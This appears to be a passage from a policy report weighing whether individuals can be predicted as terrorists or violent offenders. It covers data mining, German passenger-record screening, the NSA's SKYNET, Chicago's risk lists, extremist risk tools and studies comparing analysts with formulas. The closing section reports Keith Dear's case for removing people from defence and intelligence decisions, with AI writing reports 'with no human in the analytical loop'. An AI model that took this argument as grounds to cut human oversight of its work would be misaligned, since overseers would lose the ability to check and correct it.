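Searching for unusual behaviour of any kind requires no past attacks to learn from. Jonas and Harper objected that terrorists could defeat such a search by acting as normally as possible, which might make it worse than searching at random. This assumes that terrorists know what the system treats as normal and can keep acting that way while preparing an attack, which must sometimes be difficult. Successful evasion lowers the detection rate without reducing the number of innocent people flagged. Jonas and Harper also pointed out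 that almost everybody is unusual in some respect.

### Following leads or searching for patterns

Jonas and Harper distinguished subject-based analysis, which starts from a known person or thing and traces links to others, from pattern-based analysis, which searches large datasets for statistical signs of terrorism. They opposed only the pattern-based kind, which they called predictive data mining.

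Jonas and Harper's main example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, of links to al-Qaeda. Both had obtained California driving licences in their real names, and the San Diego telephone directory listed al-Hazmi's address. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August, it assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. The hijackers shared homes, telephone numbers and a payment card, so a search that began with these two men could have led to others. Jonas and Harper conceded that catching all 19 looks possible only in hindsight.

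This is a strong argument for software that collates records. Jonas had a professional interest in such software, as chief scientist of an IBM group that specialised in matching and analysing records of people and things. The argument also applies only to plots in which the authorities already know somebody, so it offers no way to find an attacker with no known associates.

Jonas and Harper argued against pattern-based analysis by pointing to direct marketing. Companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on predicting who would respond to an offer, yet more than 90 per cent of the people they chose did not respond. (Jonas and Harper call this share "false positives", but it is the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate *f*.) An unanswered letter wastes about a dollar, but investigating the wrong person takes up investigators' time and intrudes on someone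 innocent.

They also described an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. Soon after the September 2001 attacks, Asher searched his records for people in the United States with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper dismissed the list because it was more than 99 per cent wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

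The list is more impressive than they allowed. A random list of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have contained no hijackers, and a large agency can check 1,200 people. If the FBI had checked the people on this list in August 2001, it might have uncovered the plot. Their point about hindsight is much stronger. Asher chose his criteria after learning what the attackers were like, so the experiment does not show whom he would have picked before the attacks.

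The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) came to a similar but more qualified conclusion. Its committee judged automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", and the RUSI study used very similar wording twelve years later. The committee meant searching large databases for any anomaly that might indicate a plot. It expected that searching without a clear idea of what a threatening pattern looks like would turn up far more harmless activity than terrorism and exhaust investigators with false leads.

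The committee did see a use for searches for specific patterns that analysts have reason to think threatening. Past attacks may suggest such a pattern, or analysts may find only a few practical ways to attack a particular target. If terrorists abandon a proven method to avoid detection, they must rely on an untested one, which the committee considered a significant disadvantage for them. The committee wanted the results to guide the use of scarce investigators, but never to be the sole basis for an arrest, a search or a denial of rights.

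The committee also distinguished capability from intent. Purchases and training are evidence of what a person could do, whereas evidence of intent usually comes from whom the person talks to and what they read. The committee thought intent was much more subjective to judge and much more intrusive to investigate. In the hotline case, the drums of chemicals are evidence of capability, but nearly everything else that would distinguish a pool cleaner from a bomber concerns intent. The committee found some scientific support for detecting simple emotions from behaviour or physiological signs, little for detecting deception and none for detecting terrorist intent.

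In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) disputed Jonas and Harper's arguments, saying that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that safeguards such as tamper-proof audit records could protect privacy. These safeguards would limit misuse but would not change the share of flags that are correct. Evidence from real programmes might have settled more of the dispute, but it was scarce. When the Senate asked whether data mining had prevented any attacks, Harper (2007) replied that secrecy made it difficult to tell which programmes used it, let alone whether it worked.

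### How predictable are ordinary lives?

Babuta and colleagues had so little evidence on terrorism itself that they turned to a study of ordinary families. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers used detailed survey data on American children from birth to age nine. They competed to predict six outcomes for the children and their families when the children were 15. None of the entries was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

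To test more than six outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484, including household income and whether the teenager had sold drugs. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everybody. The median was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

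The most predictable outcomes were mostly stable facts, such as whether the child's parents were married (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). Complex models did little better than a model with a single variable, with a median gain of only 0.01. The team also discarded variables that applied to very few people, because they tended to create spurious correlations. That step would be awkward in counterterrorism, where the facts that matter most, such as an attempt to buy a gun, are very rare.

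The study used standard methods and data on only 2,121 families to predict outcomes six years ahead. A service that predicts only a few weeks ahead might do better. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that the low scores in the original challenge do not show that lives are inherently unpredictable. The scores do suggest that predictions from the data typically available will be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people.

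More data does not seem to be enough to predict what individuals will do. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some could use government records on everyone in that age group, about 6 million people. The best model based on those records identified 64 per cent of those who had a child and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of those who did not.

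Because 15 per cent of the population had a child, more than half of the model's flags were correct. With the same error rates, a system that screened 10 million people for 100 attackers would flag 64 of the attackers and about 900,000 other people, or one attacker for every 14,000 people flagged.

The contest also tested newer methods. A language model adapted to life histories and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) both did slightly worse than a conventional method based on decision trees. The conventional method improved only marginally with records on more than about 100,000 people.

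Much of the models' predictive power came from one survey question, which asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only the answers to that question scored 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best model using the full survey scored 0.76. A security service cannot expect honest answers when it asks people whether they intend to carry out an attack.

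Chance also limits prediction. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck in reproduction determined who had a child. Even a model given all the information except luck could score at most 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the assumptions. Luck must also affect whether a would-be attacker finds accomplices, loses his nerve or gets caught, but there is no biology from which to calculate how much it limits the prediction of violence.

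The best evidence that newer models predict life events better than older methods comes from Germany. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people and used it to predict the next event in a person's life. It predicted the right type of event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the older method. When the next event was death, it was right in about 30 per cent of cases, nearly three times the older method's rate.

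These improvements, especially in timing, are evidence that complex models can sometimes beat simple ones. But the 20 types of event include marriages, changes of job and diagnoses, which occur in many thousands of lives. Some follow almost automatically from others, as leaving military service follows joining it. A model trained this way would learn from almost no sequences that end in an attack.

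### Prediction among known suspects

False alarms are much less of a problem for a service that screens only its existing suspects, particularly if it can check flags easily. Banks tolerate false alarms about fraud because a call to the customer usually settles the matter. An intelligence service usually can't call a suspect, but it can have an analyst read the file before it orders surveillance.

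Suppose this check retains 90 per cent of the flagged attackers and clears 95 per cent of the other flagged people. In the illustration with 3,000 suspects, it would reduce the 172 flagged suspects to about 29, of whom 21 or 22 would attack. At an hour per file, the work would take one analyst about a month. The same check on the 100,000 flagged members of the public would take one analyst about 60 years and leave about 5,100 people, fewer than 2 per cent of them attackers. Both results assume that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the program's, which is optimistic if both rely on the same misleading records.

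Anderson drew a similar boundary in 2019. He thought behavioural analytics could refine the assessment of known suspects as well as find new ones, and he separated two kinds of indicator. Some point to immediate preparation, such as researching methods of attack. Others are general, such as personal frustrations or a change in someone's usual behaviour. He thought the general indicators might have a place in assessing people already under suspicion, and he called their use across the whole population "more controversial". His stated concern was public trust and the legitimacy of the agencies' powers, but the base rate supports the same boundary.

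He was especially concerned with closed subjects of interest, people whom MI5 had stopped investigating. They included Masood, the Manchester bomber Salman Abedi, one of the 2005 London bombers and the two men who killed the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. There were too many closed subjects for MI5 to keep investigating them all, so it was developing automated "tripwires" to alert it when one became active again. Anderson suggested that hiring a heavy vehicle or booking a flight might trigger an alert when combined with other intelligence. The improved searches had already led MI5 to reopen some investigations, but the public version of his review does not give the number reopened or the number that proved justified.

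Even among people already considered high-risk, most gave little cause for alarm. In pilot projects, MI5 and the police shared information with local authorities and other agencies about high-risk subjects whose cases had recently been closed, and these bodies helped to assess them. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the subjects showed more than minimal changes in behaviour, which surprised the officials involved.

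More alerts also take staff away from the most urgent investigations, because staff have to assess the new leads by hand. Anderson called it "something of an imponderable" whether the extra leads would be good enough to justify this. He also noted that completed attacks are too rare for anyone to measure with confidence whether a new technique reduces their number.

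## What has happened when states scored individuals?

Several governments have screened or scored individuals. Such a system can fail because its scores are wrong, or because police or agencies do nothing useful with accurate scores. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, because nobody measured the results or nobody published them.

### Air passengers in Germany

European Union countries require airlines to hand over their passengers' booking records. In Germany, a unit of the Federal Criminal Police Office has processed these records since the summer of 2018, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). The German data protection authority (BfDI) writes in *Passenger Name Records* that the unit compares each record with databases of wanted people and with "patterns" to find wanted and potentially dangerous people.

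These two comparisons are very different. A database match suggests that a passenger is someone the police already want, so it is a question of identity and predicts nothing. A pattern match picks out someone because the journey looks suspicious, which is much closer to individual-level prediction. (The EU's Court of Justice restricted the use of such patterns in 2022.)

Staff check every automated match by hand before passing it to the border authorities. The latest figures come from a government answer to parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), which also repeats the 2024 totals. An earlier Deutscher Bundestag paper gives the 2022 totals.

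| Year | Passenger records | Automated matches | Passed on after manual check | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 424 million | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2024 | 548 million | 207,409 | about 90,000 | 43% |
| 2025 | 628 million | 247,042 | 100,406 | 41% |

The system seems to have improved a great deal since an early count, in which only 277 of 94,098 matches survived the manual check, but part of the improvement may come from a change in counting. The 2025 figure treats repeated matches for the same passenger and flight as one case, while the 2022 figure counts each match separately. Even in 2025, staff rejected about 59 per cent of the cases. If all 100 of the unit's staff had done nothing but check cases, each would still have had to check nearly 2,500 a year.

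The government attributes most of the remaining cases, 76,204 referrals, to searches for objects rather than wanted people, and it has not evaluated what came of them. That leaves roughly 24,000 referrals about people, if it counted the total in the same way. Officers found the passenger and confirmed the identity in 12,819 cases. They made 1,556 arrests and refused entry to 458 people. The rest were mostly open checks, covert observation and inquiries into where somebody lived. The published figures do not show how many of these people had any connection with terrorism.

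The patterns produced 4,615 of the 247,042 cases, less than 2 per cent. The government did not report how many of these 4,615 passed the manual check, or whether any led to an arrest. The system has had some success at finding people the police were already looking for, but there is no public evidence that its predictive part works.

Investigators also use the same records to follow leads. In 2025 the unit received 7,120 requests to search past bookings in connection with a particular case, and it supplied data for 4,580 of them. Germany's domestic and foreign intelligence services made only 127 of the requests. Jonas and Harper favoured this kind of subject-based search, though the number of requests answered again doesn't show how many helped to solve a case.

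### The NSA's search for couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers by scoring a large share of Pakistan's phones. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012, describes the method. Analysts had metadata showing where about 55 million phones went and when they made or received calls. They turned this into 80 features per phone, such as the average number of incoming calls a day. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish the phones of seven known couriers from 100,000 phones chosen at random.

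The analysts tested the program by leaving out one courier at a time, training it on the other six and checking whether it could find the one left out. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples by searching the agency's reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, but a measure of how high the couriers ranked got slightly worse.

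Even these small error rates would mislabel many people because the population was so large. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that an error rate of 0.18 per cent would mislabel about 99,000 people out of 55 million. The lower rate would mislabel about 4,400.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Nextgov pointed out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who visits militants travels much as a courier does, and call records alone don't show why someone made a trip.

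The statistician Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. He told SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. He did not object to random forests themselves. The small number of couriers supports his criticism, because if a test finds three or four out of seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 90 per cent.

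The NSA had some evidence that the scores were meaningful. It was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But the agency also monitors people who are not couriers. The slides also do not rule out that some of the 21 were among the phones added for training, since those came from the agency's own reports.

The critics went too far when they inferred deaths from false positives. Nothing in the slides connects a score to a drone strike, whereas press reports about Israel's Lavender system do connect scores to strikes. The estimate of 99,000 also assumes that the NSA would act on every phone above the threshold, but the analysts reported results for the top 500. A second presentation, *SKYNET* (2015), which the American Civil Liberties Union hosts, lists "analytic triage" as a stage alongside the automated processing.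 A security researcher told SC Magazine he expected that human analysts made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so", but he was guessing.

The NSA called its results preliminary and has not published what it later learned about the other 479 phones, so nobody outside the agency can calculate the program's positive predictive value. The slides show that a badly tested prototype ranked phones better than chance, but not whether it ever led the agency to a courier or what happened to the people it flagged by mistake.

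### Chicago's list of potential victims

Police forces have published much more than intelligence agencies. The best-measured example is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which the city's police began piloting in 2013. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*.

The first version of the model predicted who would be murdered, based on whom a person had been arrested with. It counted how many of those people had later become homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of those people. Recent links counted for more. The developers fitted a curve in which the risk rose faster with each additional link to a victim. For people with many links, this implied a risk thousands of times that of the general public, which the evaluators thought was probably an artefact of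 the curve. The developers capped the figure at 500 times. Police staff then reviewed the results by hand, and district commanders received a list of 426 people.

Over the next year, Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. A perfect list of 426 names would have included them all. Better tuning could not have helped much, because 338 of the victims had no link of either kind to an earlier victim, so the model had no basis for scoring them.

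The list was still informative about relative risk. Three of the 426 people on it died, a rate of 0.7 per cent, which is more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. But more than 99 per cent of the people on the list survived the year, so an officer who visited one of them had no reason to expect that person to be killed.

The police also had no clear plan for what to do with the names. Commanders could choose their own measures, and most just told officers to contact the people listed. The RAND team watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them. People on the list were about as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide as similar people who were not. The city's murder rate was already falling before the launch and fell further afterward.

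The one clear difference was in arrests. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is shaky because it depends on nine arrests in one group and five in the other, and the department had not assigned people to the list at random. The model was built to find potential victims, but the police said that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That may have helped to solve some crimes, but the RAND team found no effect on gun violence.

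Later versions covered far more people, nearly 400,000 by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including for minor offences, but not people who had been shot and never arrested. They did not update the scores for almost two and a half years. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's date of death.

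Officers misunderstood the scores as well. About 16 per cent of the people scored were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share of gang members and associates at about 95 per cent. A score could still lead to an official warning, after which the person could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had no convictions.

The developers reported that a later version was much more accurate, with 29 per cent of the 400 highest-ranked people involved in gun violence within 18 months. But neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department said it was already using the fifth. The programme had all the failures described above, though no single version had them all. The department ended it in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants.

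### Better evidence on gun violence

A later project in Chicago had better results. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, by Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, describes a model trained on police records for almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 13 per cent were shot within 18 months, which is 128 times the city's average. Most of the 500 were not shot, but a group at such high risk is well worth helping.

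The model's predictions were useful because there was a plan for acting on them. READI Chicago offered men at high risk 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm identified some of the men from arrest and victimisation records, local outreach workers referred others, and the rest were referred on leaving prison or jail. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 of these men to an offer of a place or a control group. A randomised trial is much stronger evidence than RAND's matched comparison.

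Finding the right men was clearly a success, as the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men over 20 months. The programme's effect is less certain. The programme produced no significant change in the main outcome, an average of three measures of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent among participants, but this was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes.

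The men referred by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent and their victimisations by 43 per cent. These improvements occurred only among the men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. The algorithm's referrals had a higher predicted risk on average, but at almost every level of predicted risk, the outreach workers' referrals were later involved in more violence. The outreach workers evidently knew things that the police records did not contain. Interviews suggested that they also filtered out men who did not seem ready to change.

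This is the best evidence that scoring individuals can help a public authority prevent violence, and it also supports combining a score with human knowledge. The comparison between the two kinds of referral was planned in advance, but the finding about outreach referrals with high scores came from an exploratory analysis, so another trial would have to confirm it. Errors also did little harm, because a false positive at worst meant offering a job and therapy to a man who did not need them.

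Counterterrorism lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. Chicago had about 4,600 shooting and homicide victims in an average 20-month period, so researchers had many cases to learn from and could soon check their predictions. Many of the people at risk had long police records (the men in the trial averaged more than 17 prior arrests), while a terrorist may have none. Authorities can also act more openly on predictions of who will be shot than on predictions of who will attack, because they can tell potential victims about the danger. A security service that offered a suspected bomber a job might reveal that it was watching him.

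In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that the UK's Ministry of Justice had been working on a "homicide prediction project", later renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry said it was researching whether more data could improve the assessment of convicted offenders on probation, and promised a report. Statewatch believed the project also used data about people without convictions, which officials denied. England and Wales have about one homicide per 100,000 people a year, so the low base rate makes predicting homicide there more like predicting terrorism than predicting shootings in Chicago. The rate is higher among people on probation, but the ministry would still need to show how many of those its model flagged went on to kill.

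### Structured judgement about extremists

Prisons, probation services and police already assess the risk posed by known extremists, mostly with structured professional judgement, in which an assessor works through a list of factors and decides how they fit together in each case. An actuarial tool assigns points to each factor and converts the total into a risk level by a fixed rule. An assessor using structured judgement may reach different conclusions about two people who would get the same actuarial score.

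Three tools are especially common in the research. TRAP-18 is mainly for lone attackers, and combines ten long-standing characteristics with eight warning behaviours that may appear closer to an attack, such as telling a third party about the plan. ERG 22+, developed for the prison and probation services in England and Wales, has 22 factors that cover a person's intent, capability and engagement with a cause. The plus sign means that assessors can add other factors that seem relevant. VERA-2R is for suspected or convicted extremists at different stages of the criminal process.

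In the hotline case, an assessor using one of these tools would need much more than three records and a tip. They would want to know whether the man has a cause, whom he talks to and what might hold him back. The assessor would then explain what might make him dangerous. An investigator can question that explanation but would find little to question in a score of 0.81.

Assessors mostly agree with each other when they use these tools. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023), trained researchers rated convicted Dutch terrorists from extensive judicial files. The study compared different assessors' ratings in 30 cases and repeated ratings by the same assessor in 33. Agreement was generally good to excellent, although six indicators had low reliability. These conditions favour agreement, and a police officer with a thin file and a deadline might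 well be less consistent.

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong, so a tool also needs predictive validity, meaning that its ratings match what people later do. The evidence for predictive validity is much weaker. An Australian study, *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024), applied VERA-2R to 50 extremist offenders. It found good agreement between the two assessors, who also wrote the study, but low predictive validity. The risk profiles of violent and non-violent offenders did differ. A sample of 50 is too small to be conclusive, but the result gives no reason to trust the tool's predictions.

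The systematic reviews found little more evidence on whether such tools can predict behavior. Clesle (2024) covered psychological tools and computer algorithms for detecting violent extremists, and reported that data on predictive validity was seldom available. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found no study that had followed extremist offenders over time to test whether a tool had predicted who would reoffend. In several studies, researchers assessed people whose outcome was already known. The review calls this "postdictive" validity, because such a study cannot show that a tool can forecast what people will do. The review appeared in December 2025, but its literature search stopped at the end of 2021.

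This evidence is too weak to support the RUSI study's claim that approaches which include professional judgement do better than purely statistical ones. To test the claim on extremists, researchers would have to apply both types of approach to the same people and wait for the outcomes. The December 2025 review does not allow this comparison because it covered only one actuarial scale and excluded tools that require large social media databases. RUSI may be right, but a lack of good statistical models for terrorism does not prove that assessors predict it better.

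Research on ordinary crime is mostly more favourable to statistical prediction. In their survey of the earlier literature, Saunders and colleagues describe actuarial methods as moderately accurate, and more reliable and valid than the subjective predictions they replaced. The literature on statistical prediction of violence is also larger. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) found 38 studies that developed or tested machine-learning models for violent behaviour of all kinds. However, formulas that outperform unaided opinion may not outperform an assessor with a structured list, and models trained on thousands of assaults may not transfer to terrorism.

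The READI trial is the best support for RUSI's position, because outreach workers picked up risks that the algorithm missed. But the workers knew the neighbourhoods well and did not use a structured tool, and the men they referred benefited only if the algorithm also rated them high-risk. The trial therefore supports using both sources of information, but not the stronger claim that judgement is better than statistics.

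Structured judgement may be worthwhile for a prison or probation service even if it predicts poorly. Staff have to decide how to supervise a convicted extremist anyway, and a list of factors can help them notice a new grievance or a renewed contact. They can also record their reasons, which lets others challenge the decision.

Better evidence will come slowly, because few countries have enough cases. Belgium convicted more than 650 people of terrorism-related offences between 2006 and 2024. If a hypothetical 5 per cent of them later committed another such offence, a study of all of them would have only about 33 reoffenders from whom to estimate a tool's accuracy.

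## Do statistical models and AI forecasters judge better than analysts?

Formulas have usually done at least as well as experts when researchers have compared them on the same cases. Psychologists have had evidence of this since the 1950s, and it seriously challenges the RUSI team's view that professional judgement improves on statistics. The evidence on political and economic events is more recent. In 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters in two public tests, although intelligence analysts face problems that neither test includes.

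### Formulas and clinicians

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, traced the first comparison of the two methods to Illinois in 1928. The sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were in each one's favour. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own predictions, were slightly more accurate than the count about who would succeed on parole but much less accurate about who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

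Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person thinks about the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines the evidence. The statistical method did as well or better in every study. (Meehl had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie.)

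Grove later assembled 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and violence. He counted a difference in accuracy only if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the humans were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties. In most of the studies the humans had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had extra information. Experience and professional training made little or no difference. A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also found that statistical methods were more accurate, by 13 per cent in its most rigorous comparisons.

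Human observation can still be valuable when a formula does the predicting. In a 1941 study of 343 patients with schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted how patients would respond to electroshock therapy in about 81 per cent of cases, compared with about 45 per cent for psychiatrists. Yet many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatrists' observations were useful, but the scale was much better at combining them. An agency could divide the work in the same way, with analysts rating how reliable a source is or how specific a threat sounds, and a rule combining the ratings. Structured professional judgement does not go this far, because the assessor combines the ratings.

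Grove and Meehl rejected the argument that statistical prediction and human judgment complement each other. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. An agency that always gives the analyst the last word chooses human judgment in every such disagreement, and this research suggests that this is usually the wrong choice where a validated formula exists.

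But nearly half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl credit ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper, and Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The saving would be smaller in counterterrorism, where analysts would read a serious suspect's file anyway. The studies also needed many cases with known outcomes. When practitioners objected that they had no formula for their own work, Grove and Meehl replied that "one cannot use something one does not have". Security services have no formula for terrorist attacks. Grove and Meehl thought that such practitioners could turn their pooled opinions into a rule that would almost certainly match their own judgment, but attacks are too rare for a service to check whether its rule does.

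### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but it does not take into account that he has just broken his leg. Someone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the prediction.

The exception is narrow. A broken leg is an objective fact that an observer can hardly be mistaken about, and it makes a trip to the cinema very unlikely. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely had information this good and so should rarely overrule a valid formula. Someone who treats every interesting detail as equally strong evidence will overrule the formula far too often.

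The RUSI team's warning about context that matters in only one case is a broken-leg argument. Intelligence services may well see more such cases than psychologists do. If the man in the hotline case turned out to be in hospital, his score of 0.81 would be a poor guide to the coming week. An intercepted message that calls off a plot could be equally decisive. Much other intelligence is less certain, such as an informant's remark that the man has calmed down, which may be mistaken or a lie. A service could find out how well its analysts tell decisive information from doubtful information by recording each time they overrule a system and checking later whether they were right.

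In response to a related objection, Grove and Meehl argued that statistics about groups are relevant even when an assessor must judge one unique person. They asked readers to imagine being forced to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and the other with five. The odds would matter to anyone choosing between the revolvers, even though they would pull the trigger only once.

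They conceded that it is hard to decide which group to compare a person with. The man in the hotline case belongs among people who buy pool chemicals, former subjects of interest and people whom a colleague has reported. The share who attack is different in each group, and a service has no obvious way to choose between them, whereas anyone can work out the odds with a revolver by counting the bullets.

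### How accurate are experts and analysts?

To compare forecasts of events, researchers mostly use the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Suppose an analyst gives a coup an 80 per cent chance:

- The coup happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
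- No coup happens: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, summarise a 2005 study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The experts forecast more accurately than undergraduates, but even the best of them were far less accurate than the better statistical models. The experts were also overconfident, and experience did not make them more accurate.

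Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which he wrote with colleagues, reports on a tournament where 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some people consistently forecast better than others. They tended to have higher cognitive ability and more political knowledge, and to be more open-minded. Training in probability and discussion in teams also helped. The best performers in this line of research became known as superforecasters.

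Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports omitted them. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. In 94 per cent of cases, they gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. Their mean Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best experts in Tetlock's 2005 study.

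This comparison favors the analysts because the two groups answered different questions. One of the Canadian forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war in the next six months, which many newspaper readers could have predicted. However, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

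The analysts' main fault was too much caution. Mandel and Barnes corrected for it with a formula that pushed each probability *f* further from 50 per cent:

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

Setting *a* to 2.2 turns a forecast of 75 per cent into about 92 per cent. The correction cut the typical gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simple formula therefore improved on good analysts, as Meehl would have expected. However, Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 to fit the same forecasts they were correcting, and they advise other agencies to study their own analysts first.

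Nobody else answered the questions that the Canadian analysts did, so the study shows that these analysts were good but not whether a machine would have been better. Comparing a whole agency's reports with another method is harder. *Too soon to tell* examines an attempt to compare the US intelligence community's internal prediction market with its written reports. Readers estimated the probability that each report implied, but their estimates closely tracked their own opinions, so the comparison may have measured the readers' judgment more than the reports'. The readers' own forecasts, made individually, were about as accurate as the market's.

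Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence organisations seldom measure how accurate their forecasts are. Analysts avoid numerical probabilities, agencies do not routinely record outcomes, and some may worry about what the results would show. Without such records, an agency cannot know whether a machine's forecasts would be better than its analysts'.

### Dear's case for machines

In 2019, the year before the RUSI study came out, RUSI's own journal published a case for letting machines take over some decisions. Its author was Keith Dear, a wing commander in the Royal Air Force with a doctorate in experimental psychology. Dear, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, predicted four changes in defence:

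- Predictive analytics would allow much earlier intervention.
- AI would outperform people in more and more areas, forcing them to take themselves "out of the loop".
- AI would give advice that was correct but difficult to explain.
- In the short term, decision-makers would have to spell out their assumptions so that others could compare their reasoning with the machine's.

The slides for *The Science of Information Warfare*, a talk by Dear (2019), use the blunter heading "Out of the loop & off the team". On this view, nobody has to order people out, because a commander whose hunches are repeatedly worse than a program's judgments has a strong reason to stop relying on those hunches.

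In *More Science, Less Art*, Dear applied the idea to intelligence, using his own routine as an example. He received hundreds of reports on a topic, picked out 30 or 40 by their titles, and read 10 or 20 in depth. He thought a program could learn to do most of this, and that a language model that looked for evidence of "capability, opportunity and intent" could then produce useful reports "with no human in the analytical loop".

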